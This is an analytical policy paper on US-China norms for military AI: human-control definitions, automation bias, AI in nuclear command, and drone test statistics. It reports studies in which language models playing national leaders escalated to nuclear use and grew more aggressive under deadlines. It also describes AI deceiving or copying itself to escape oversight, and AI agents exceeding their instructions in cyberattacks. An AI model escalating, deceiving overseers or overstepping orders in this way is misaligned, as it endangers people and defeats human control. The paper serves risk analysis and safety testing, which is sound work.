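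### The Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries

American and Chinese experts have worked on this vocabulary for years in a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks whose results may inform governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run the talks. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a recorded discussion among participants, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said Brookings proposed the dialogue after a session on AI at a forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start it on the American side, said he and his colleagues feared that two rivals building up military AI without talking would stumble into a conflict neither wanted. They began with two countries because norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had also emerged bilaterally before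 other states adopted them.

Early on, the participants found that they could not be sure what the other side's words meant. Each team therefore wrote its own glossary to explain its experts' terms to the other, instead of negotiating a shared one. Brookings (2024) published the American list in August 2024 and added to it in March 2025 and January 2026, and Tsinghua published companion lists. By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds and each side had issued three reports on terminology (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). Progress on individual words was slow. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025).

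The American glossary takes its definition of meaningful human control from an earlier paper by Horowitz and Scharre. The definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure their actions are lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must also have prepared the weapon and its operators so that control is effective. The definition describes how good a human decision has to be but not when the person must make it, so a drafter needs both this definition and a choice between approval, a veto and advance limits.

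Jeong and Yeo write in *Preventing Blind Trust* that American terminology lacks the concept of human control altogether and that the Chinese side has begun to define it more concretely. The first claim is wrong about the dialogue, where the American glossary contains an entry for the concept. It is closer to the truth about official US policy, since Directive 3000.09 uses the term "judgment". Jeong and Yeo are right that the two sides have not finalised an agreed glossary.

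The American and Chinese glossary entries define "loss of control" differently. The American entry, from Brookings, defines it as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so it worked from the ordinary meaning of "control", which is steering something and keeping it within bounds. It therefore gives loss of control two dimensions: people may become unable to control the machine, or the machine may fail to operate according to set rules or human wishes. A patrol drone might, for example, cross a boundary because of a faulty sensor but turn back when its operator orders it to. A Chinese official could reasonably call that a loss of control, while an American using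 the Brookings entry could deny it because the operator could still direct the drone. If the two governments had promised to notify each other whenever they lost control of a system, China could expect to be told about such an incident with an American drone, while the United States saw no reason to report it.

The glossaries don't bind anybody, and Brookings states that none of its definitions are official. They may still influence governments. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American delegation, pointed out that the dialogue had found agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the experts contributed to that. Since 2019 the experts have produced two lists side by side, and in September Jiang in effect asked for one pair of entries to be turned into a single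 text.

### Four systems and the word "major"

The table applies the three meanings to four systems to make the differences easier to see. It also addresses whether each system would be carrying out a "major military action".

| System | Does a person approve each act? | Can a person stop it? | Does a person set limits beforehand? | Is it a major military action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commander approves machine-made target lists | Yes, if the commander considers each target; no, if the commander signs the whole list | Yes, until the weapon is on its way | Only if someone has set rules for which targets the software may list | One strike may not be, but a list of hundreds of targets probably is |
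| A ship's automatic missile defence | No, as the crew has only seconds | Yes in principle, with little time to do it | Yes: the captain switches it on and chooses what it may fire at | No if it hits a missile, yes if it hits an airliner |
| A drone swarm that a person releases | No, the person approves only the release | Only while the link holds | Yes, if the order fixes an area, a time and a type of target | It depends whether one counts the drones or what they destroy |
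| A cyber defence that strikes back | No | Rarely, as the exchange may end before anyone notices | Yes, if the rules name the networks it may enter | It may kill nobody and still disable a command network |

No single meaning of human control works for all four. A rule requiring human approval of every act would ban the missile defence, which is the least alarming because it mostly shoots at objects about to hit the ship. If the rule required only limits set in advance, it would permit all four, including the cyber defence, which could strike a rival's command network at a moment nobody chose. Requiring a human veto is a middle option, but people may not be able to use it in practice with the swarm or the cyber defence.

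A joint text could avoid this by defining human control separately for each kind of system. For target lists, it could require a person to approve each target. For missile defence, it could accept a human veto combined with limits on direction, speed and type of target. For swarms, it could require a time limit on attacks, so that drones that lose contact don't keep fighting indefinitely. It could let automatic cyber defences block an intruder on their own side's networks but require a person's approval before they enter anyone else's. Negotiators would have more to argue about than with one sentence on human control, but they would be arguing about things engineers could build.

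Cyber capabilities need their own clause because the existing texts largely leave them out. Directive 3000.09 excludes them, and China's description of unacceptable weapons begins with lethality. Even the word "weapon" may not cover code. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines weapons as combat instruments and devices that directly kill enemy forces, destroy facilities or defend against attack, and whether code is a device in that sense is open to dispute.

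The last column of the table is the hardest to settle, because people can measure "major" by the size of an operation, the damage it does or the other side's likely response. Sinking one patrol boat is a small operation, but it could provoke a very large response. The response matters most for preventing unintended war, but it is the hardest to write down in advance, and each government would be guessing at the other's reaction. A list of protected targets would be easier to apply. It might include any crewed ship or aircraft, any target on the other side's territory and any part of its military command network. An attack on any of these would count as major, however small the weapon.

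Two proposals avoid the word. Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, proposed that a person must authorise any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled platforms, in peacetime and routine encounters between American and Chinese forces, such as when one side's ships shadow the other's. Both crews can usually tell whether they are in such an encounter, so the two sides would not have to argue about size. The rule would need an exception for a ship under missile attack, because it would otherwise forbid the automatic defence in the table. Sun, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, would instead extend the nuclear principle to other strategic systems with high deterrence potential. He concedes that the two sides would still have to define which systems those are, and would begin that work in Track II talks.

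Sisson proposes a method for deciding where strict rules should come first. She divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases: something initiates it, a system acts, the action has effects, and the other state responds. The cause may be a technical failure (such as a model error that nobody can identify), a government's decision to disrupt or destroy something, or an unauthorised act. Governments could rank the causes by risk (probability multiplied by seriousness), by the number of scenarios in which each could lead to a crisis, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. She admits that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, so ranking by risk is mostly impractical. Sun adds that counting scenarios includes only those somebody has thought of, and that ranking by readiness may overlook an immature technology that suddenly advances. He would start with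 systems close to deployment and keep watching the rest. Under that approach, target lists and missile defences would need agreed definitions first, because militaries already use them.

### What a person's approval is worth

Of the four systems in the table, target lists are the most exposed to automation bias, although they look the safest because they are the only one that can pass the test of approval.

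*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 paper by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey experiment on how readily people defer to a machine. It involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, with a description of the adviser's competence, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser.

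The participants were ordinary adults looking at a screen, with no lives at stake, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to trained officers. Still, the shape of the curve suggests that a short course may not cure automation bias, and could move a wary officer into the range where people trust the machine too much.

Evidence from real operations supports this. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. In a 2024 CSET brief, Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, which also defends against missiles and aircraft. They linked the risk of automation bias to how each service trained its crews and how much it left to the machine. Organisations may therefore be able to reduce automation bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the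 Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) calls the human in the loop a "myth" and emphasises people's habit of handing part of their thinking to a tool.

The best-known recent case is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected Hamas operatives. Jeong and Yeo recount that operators reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target. At that rate, one officer could clear 180 people in an hour, and every resulting strike would count as human-approved. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". On the Chinese side, Sun likewise complains that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene.

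Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that it is far too late to exercise control when an AI asks its overseer to approve or veto a strike. They have a point, since by then the software has selected which facts the officer sees and filtered out other possible targets. But earlier choices can't completely replace the final approval. Whoever wrote the rules for the target list a month ago didn't know that a family would be in the building tonight, and an officer with time to look might notice. People also misidentify targets without machines, and the wariest participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment risked ignoring good advice. The evidence shows that a signature alone proves little about human control, but it doesn't show that approval is useless.

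A definition of approval should therefore include the conditions that make refusal possible. The officer should decide on each target separately, see the evidence behind each recommendation, have a minimum time to consider it, and be able to refuse without justifying the delay. Each military should also record how often its officers refuse. An officer who accepts 500 recommendations in a row may have excellent software or may have stopped checking, and commanders can find out which by adding known errors to the list during exercises. Jeong and Yeo suggest that the two countries could use unofficial talks to discuss how they train such officers, including the cases and dilemmas they use. These talks would not require either side to reveal real targets or agree on a minimum time for review.

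## Deciding which parts of nuclear command and control to close to AI

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the leader who makes that decision depends on many other people and machines. Satellites and radars scan for missiles, officers judge whether an alarm is real, advisers offer options, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. A software error early in this chain can lead a leader who has full control of the decision to respond to an attack that isn't happening. A drafter therefore has to specify which functions a rule closes to AI, which it opens to limited use of AI, and which it leaves unrestricted.

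### Six functions and how AI could fail in each

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found far more official material on the US nuclear command chain than on China's. Most public information about the Chinese chain comes from secondary sources, such as a 2024 report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. Even for the United States, the evidence often shows only where AI might be used.

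Early-warning satellites and radars detect missile launches. AI could help distinguish missiles from harmless signals, or predict the path of a hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres in flight and is harder to track than an ordinary warhead. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on such predictions, Saalman writes, and a Chinese state missile company began work in 2015 on combining data from several radars. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military, the latest from December 2025, describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. Chinese leaders would then depend much more on their sensors than if they planned to absorb a strike before retaliating.

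*Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes two ways AI early-warning software could raise a false alarm. In conditions outside its training, it may mistake radar reflections from an atmospheric disturbance for missiles. It may also have learned its training examples too closely and mistake a routine exercise for an attack because the two look alike. The software could also miss a real attack. Training on simulated attacks may not remove these faults.

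**Assessment.** Officers then have to work out what an alarm means by comparing sensors, considering what the other country has been doing and judging whether it would plausibly attack. AI could combine this information faster than staff can. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised by Saalman, argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other. But officers may be unable to see why the software reached its conclusion. Another Chinese expert she cites warns that this opacity would make people doubt a system's decisions in an emergency, when they have the least time to check them.

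AI could advise a leader by listing military options, predicting the other side's response or recommending targets. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, helps select the targets. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also asked for data scientists, which suggests that the work was at an early stage. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The PLA has bought software for decision-making and modelling, according to Saalman, but the contracts she lists don't show that it advises anyone on nuclear use. Bad advice is harder to notice than a broken sensor because a reckless recommendation can be well argued.

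**Decision.** Only the president can authorise US nuclear use, while in China that authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A government could hand this decision to a machine by programming it to launch under set conditions. Such a machine could act on a false alarm before anyone could question it. Russia's Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, is the closest example, though Guerra classes it as semi-autonomous. No country has announced plans to fully automate its nuclear forces with advanced AI.

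**Transmission.** The network must deliver genuine orders even after an attack, and never deliver false ones. AI could find a working radio path when others fail, or detect an intruder. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is still making progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. In China, orders for a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to the 2024 report that Saalman cites. That would make launches faster but leave fewer officers who could question a strange message. AI on either country's network could block a genuine order as suspicious or accept a forged one.

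**Maintenance.** AI could predict which parts will wear out and speed up the simulations that engineers use to check ageing warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, published a strategy for such uses in March 2024. Chinese sources mostly discuss civilian nuclear plants, though Saalman notes that some of that work could also have military uses. A wrong prediction could leave the same fault in many weapons, but engineers usually have months to find it.

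### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. This would be true of a system that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 periods without one, if the chance of an attack in any given period were 1 in 10 million.

In a billion such periods, there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms (99 of 10,099) would be real. If each period lasts an hour, the system would give a false alarm about once every 11 years.

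These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack. Changing them one at a time shows which improvements would help.

| Change to the assumed figures | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | About 1% |
| The system detects every attack | About 1% |
| False alarms become 10 times rarer | About 9% |
| False alarms become 100 times rarer | About 50% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 | About 91% |
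| Two independent systems with the original figures both raise an alarm | About 99.9% |

Detecting more attacks barely changes how much a leader should trust an alarm. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and AI might do that. The crisis row is more worrying, because the same alarm from the same equipment goes from almost certainly false to probably real. Only the estimate of the other side's intentions has changed, so a leader who overestimates the danger will also trust the alarm too much.

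The last row depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. If one AI model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a single fault could produce both alarms, so the second would add little evidence. Two separate models trained on the same simulated attacks might also fail on the same inputs.

Past false alarms show why separate evidence matters. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into live American warning computers, which then showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

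On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, Jeong and Yeo's article in The Diplomat, claims that the Soviet Union would have retaliated immediately if he had reported an attack. That claim is too strong, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But they would have had less time to decide, and a trusted officer would have told them that an attack was under way.

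None of these systems used modern AI, so keeping AI out would not prevent such errors. Better software might have caught the 1980 fault, since erratic missile counts are easy to flag. The 1979 error could be harder for AI to catch, because a model trained on simulated attacks might classify a training exercise as a real attack with high confidence.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

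Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. These experiments are most relevant to the advice function. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the best-known one, notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to do more of the work of selecting targets and assessing escalation.

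In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions could differ from their announcements. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

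At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a simulated accident turned into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

GPT-5.2's behaviour matters most for anyone testing such a system, because it changed when games had a stated deadline. The model was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it won 75% of its games with one, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale ending at 1,000. A tester who tried only open-ended crises would have thought it cautious and missed how it might behave in a real missile alarm, which leaves only minutes to respond.

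The game's rules explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that kept escalating may simply have been playing well. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about every result, and that newer models may behave differently.

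No people played the game either, so the study can't show that they would have been more careful under the same rules. A New York Post headline claimed that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) calls the headline accurate and reports that models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". That figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear use, and most individual moves were milder. The article is more persuasive in its main argument that fear of an AI launching weapons draws attention away from more realistic dangers.

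Two earlier studies, both from 2024, had similar findings. According to Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues, who did include a human comparison, found that their models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and that the scenario's wording strongly affected what the models did.

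This evidence is too weak to predict what a military system would recommend in a real crisis, but it does show that a polite and careful chatbot may not give careful nuclear advice. A government that wants to use a language model to inform its leader's decisions should at least test how the model responds to deadlines, accidents, and situations where the right advice is to accept a loss.

### What each country requires of itself

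The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, contains the broadest American commitment. It promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This covers much more than the Lima statement, because "informing" includes warning, assessment and advice, and "executing" includes transmitting the decision. But the commitment requires a human presence without excluding AI, and it does not define "critical".

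The sentence attracted little attention when officials wrote it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon staff found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about. Britain and France adopted similar commitments in 2022. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council, says in the same interview that Washington then spent a couple of years seeking one from China. He recalls that both governments included the resulting Lima sentence in their readouts, though he wouldn't call it an agreement.

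The 2022 policy's current standing is uncertain. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, but Saalman notes it has not explicitly overturned the earlier one. Cotton repeated the sentence almost word for word in his March 2025 testimony, two months into Trump's second term.

A law would be harder to drop than a policy. In 2023, a bipartisan group led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". Congress has not passed the bill, but it included a weaker statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. That act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action.

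China has published nothing as detailed. Its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first limits when it would use them but doesn't address what part machines may play. The November 2025 white paper says that humans should take "ultimate responsibility" for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. Saalman regards this as a return to broader language after Lima, because it doesn't single out nuclear weapons. A Chinese official could answer that nuclear weapons are obviously relevant, but the white paper doesn't mention warning, advice or the transmission of orders. China has also declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 international summit on military AI and calls for human control over nuclear use.

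Under a joint rule covering warning and transmission, Washington would therefore mostly be confirming its existing policy, while Beijing would have to say something new about a system it keeps secret.

### Three places to draw the line

A joint rule could exclude AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. A broader rule could also exclude it from transmitting orders and limit its use in warning systems, and the broadest could exclude it from the whole command and control chain.

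| Function | Decision only | Decision and transmission, with limits on warning | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Open | Open, if people confirm each alarm with separate evidence | Closed |
| Assessment | Open | Open, if officers can see the original data | Closed |
| Advice to the leader | Open | Open, unless the text adds a limit | Closed |
| Decision | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Transmission | Open | Closed to AI that creates, changes or approves orders | Closed |
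| Maintenance | Open | Open | Closed |

A rule that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons is the easiest to agree on, because both countries have already accepted the principle. It is short, and neither side has to reveal how its warning network works. It also allows AI that could make nuclear forces safer. In ChinaTalk, McGuire calls a ban on all AI in nuclear command "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection.

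The main objection to a decision-only rule is that it bans something nobody planned to do. The reaction McGuire got at the Pentagon supports this objection. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, though they have not formally renounced such algorithms.

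The objection is mostly right, but a few people do want such a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Armageddon on Autopilot* cites two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own automatic retaliation system. It also reports their survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, about a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO defended Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when it was backed by an automated system. A government could be tempted to automate for that reason. Neither side gives up much by agreeing to a ban while neither wants the weapon, and a ban would be much harder to negotiate once one of them had built it.

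Still, the decision-only rule does little about false alarms. It would let an AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a president approved the response. With only minutes to decide, a president could approve it as a formality, as reviewers of machine-made target lists have already done.

The middle option addresses this by protecting the checks that worked in 1979 and 1980. AI could flag a possible launch, but officers could not report an attack to the leader until they had confirmed it with sensor data that no AI had filtered. People would also have to create and authenticate every launch order.

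Critics can object that confirmation takes time. A missile needs only about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and one from a nearby submarine needs less. Supporters of AI in warning argue that faster detection gives leaders longer to think. If software saves three minutes, the leader benefits when procedures reserve those minutes for checking the alarm, but the benefit disappears if commanders use them to launch sooner or the other side responds by speeding up its own forces. A rule that allowed AI in warning could therefore require each country to use the time saved for human review.

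Excluding AI from transmission would also rule out software that makes a genuine order more likely to arrive by rerouting messages around damaged links. A leader who doubts that orders will get through after an attack has a reason to launch before it lands. The ban should therefore cover AI that creates, changes or approves an order, but not software that only finds a working path for a message people have already authenticated.

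Closing the whole chain to AI would replace arguments about what counts as advice or assessment with an argument about what counts as AI, since nuclear command has used automation for decades. It would also forbid useful maintenance and cybersecurity tools, while leaving in place the older kinds of equipment that caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Neither government is likely to accept a complete ban, because both are looking for more ways to use AI in nuclear command and control.

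The middle option is the best target for a drafter, although it will take longer to negotiate than one sentence about the decision. In The Diplomat, Jeong and Yeo suggest starting by splitting the human "loop" into separate processes and bargaining over each. The United States might, for example, accept full human control of nuclear targeting in return for a Chinese commitment on the final decision. The two promises need not match, which matters because, as they explain, a pledge Washington has already made unilaterally gives Beijing little in exchange for its own.

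A first text could contain four commitments:

- Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons, and no AI may create, change or approve the order.
- No AI output alone may count as confirmation of an attack. Officers must confirm it with separate sensor data.
- Anyone who gives the leader advice that an AI produced must identify it as such, and must be able to explain the reasons without relying on the AI.
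- Each side may use AI for maintenance and to protect its own networks.

There is probably time to work this out. Perry World House argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough that an agreement reached now can govern capabilities that will keep changing for years.

### Attacks on the other side's nuclear command

Each of these options governs only what a country does with its own forces, so none would stop an AI from disabling the other country's warning radars or cutting its leader off from the launch units. Two proposals address that danger. Sisson would allow only humans to start a cyberattack on nuclear command, and Jiang would set a red line against autonomous attacks. Jiang would also protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, according to The Straits Times.

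Sisson's rule still permits such an attack if a person orders it, so it guards only against accidents, such as an AI agent going beyond its instructions. A complete ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command would be safer for both countries but harder to agree on, because each military may want the option in a war. The narrower rule is a reasonable first step, since neither government gains from an attack that its own leaders didn't choose.

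It is hard to know which networks the rule protects. China's missile force has both conventional and nuclear missions, and some of its missiles, including the DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead. According to the 2024 report that Saalman cites, Chinese early-warning data is analysed at joint theatre command posts, which would also help to run a conventional war. Guerra warns that a Pentagon programme to connect sensors across the services mixes the controls for conventional and nuclear weapons, but Cotton presented closer integration of the two as a strength.

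An American commander could tell an AI agent to disable the air defences around a Chinese port. If the agent found that the radars shared a network with a theatre command post, it might shut the network down. That could also disable part of China's nuclear warning system, and officials in Beijing might conclude that Washington was preparing a first strike. No one would have ordered an attack on nuclear command, and the agent might have had no way of knowing that it had made one.

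The two governments could exchange lists of protected networks, but a precise list would reveal targets to the other side. They could instead name types of system, such as missile-warning satellites, their ground stations and the links between national leaders and launch units. Each side would then have to guess which networks belong to those systems, and it might guess wrong.

A safer rule would require human approval before any AI enters or disrupts a military command network at theatre level or above, whether or not the attacker believes the network serves nuclear forces. The commander in the example could still attack the radars, but the agent would need approval before acting against the command post. Commanders will dislike the delay. Either side could also exploit the rule by running ordinary military traffic through its protected networks, although the rule would only slow attacks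 on those networks, not forbid them.

A rule that applies whenever an AI "enters" a nuclear command network would cover spying, which a ban on AI-initiated "attacks" would leave out. This matters because the defender may be unable to tell spying from sabotage. An AI that breaks in to copy files may use the same methods as one that breaks in to disable the network. Both governments will want to keep spying on each other, so a complete ban on intrusion is unlikely, but they could still agree that a person must authorise each intrusion.

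Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads raise a similar problem for the definition of human control. The United States uses "human control" for nuclear decisions and the looser "human judgment" for conventional weapons, and Saalman warns that this could complicate norms for platforms used for both. A country watching a DF-26 launch does not know which type of warhead the missile carries, even though the officer who fires it does. The joint text could apply the nuclear standard to every launch of a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, even if the warhead is conventional. Both militaries would give up some freedom to automate conventional strikes with those missiles.

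## Testing military AI and choosing what to share about it

A rule that drones must stop attacking when they lose contact only works if the drones do stop. Each military has to test this on its own drones, and neither can see the other's results. The two governments could make each other safer by comparing how they test. But careful testing also produces better weapons, so each has to decide how much to tell the other.

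### Testing a drone step by step

Suppose a navy wants a drone to patrol a strait, identify enemy warships and send its operator a list of targets. The drone's worst error would be to mark a civilian ship as a warship.

Testers first define the task and the conditions. Requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Nobody could test a requirement to "find enemy warships reliably." A usable requirement would name the waters, the types of ship, the weather, the amount of jamming and what the drone should do when it is unsure. It would also set separate limits for mistaking civilian ships for warships and for missing warships, because designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

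Testers then use simulation, because there are far too many conditions to cover in real flights. Fifteen factors with four settings each make about a billion combinations, and twenty make about a trillion. The guidebook gives the same range for the number of conditions an autonomous system might meet. Testers can choose a few dozen simulated runs that together include every pair of settings, such as fog with jamming, at least once. These runs would still miss faults that appear only when three or four conditions coincide. Testers also need real flights to check that the simulated sea resembles the real one.

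The drone must be tested on images its developers have never seen, since software can do well on familiar pictures without having learned to recognise ships in general. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, therefore tells testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers.

A separate team then tries to make the drone fail. It might paint a fishing boat to look like a warship, put a heat source on its deck or jam the drone's satellite navigation. The manual also requires tests against data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an enemy tricks the finished model.

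The sailors who will use the drone, rather than the manufacturer's engineers, then operate it in field trials. Testers measure whether these sailors can predict what the drone will do and notice when it is wrong. Technical scores may not correlate directly with performance in operations (CNAS 2025). A model that labels 99% of ships correctly may be of little use if its operator can't tell which labels are wrong.

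Testers have to repeat much of this work after each update, because the earlier results apply to the earlier version. A drone retrained to recognise a new class of frigate may become worse at recognising ferries. Some systems also keep learning in service, so a test shows only how they behaved at the time. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might then stop at brown ground that is safe to cross.

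Finally, the navy monitors the drone in use, recording errors and checking whether conditions still match those in the tests, and it keeps a way to restore an earlier version of the software. Crews also find new uses for equipment. The guidebook mentions the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. If sailors started using the drone to hunt small boats, its record with frigates would be weak evidence of how well it would do.

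### How many clean trials are enough

Each trial is one encounter with a civilian ship, and the drone fails if it marks that ship as a warship. If the drone's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%. That rate, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*.

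After 30,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with about 95% confidence that a drone fails no more than once in 10,000 encounters. A drone that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing all 30,000 trials without a failure. If the drone fails once during the test, the testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim, because they have to count the chance of either no failures or one.

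| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Mechanical and electrical engineers often use this method, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), and they need few trials when their targets are modest. Showing that a part works 90% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes only 22 trials without a failure. Weapons need more trials because their tolerable failure rate is much lower.

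A contractor could also cheat by restarting the test after every failure. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-trial test on one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. If engineers repair the software after a failure, they have good reason to restart the count, but they should still report the failure.

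The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange at sea. Suppose the navy collects its 30,000 encounters on 300 flights, with 100 ships per flight. The drone sees every ship on a flight in the same weather and through the same lens, so the results may be correlated. In the worst case, the encounters count as only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. Flying on more days would help more than photographing more ships on the same day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with correlated tests, and one of its examples uses the same target of 1 in 10,000.

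To save time, a navy may want to include its existing beliefs about the drone in the assessment, such as confidence based on an earlier version's performance. Bayesian statistics allows this by combining a prior belief with the test results. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior belief. It recommends using the most pessimistic prior belief consistent with what the testers know.

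### Why a clean record can mislead

Even 30,000 independent trials measure the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the drone wrongly marks 1 civilian ship in 100,000 in clear weather but 1 in 100 in fog. If 1% of the test encounters took place in fog, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 9,000. In a month when 30% of encounters took place in fog, the same drone would fail about 1 time in 330. A single failure rate is therefore much less useful to a commander than a separate rate for each condition.

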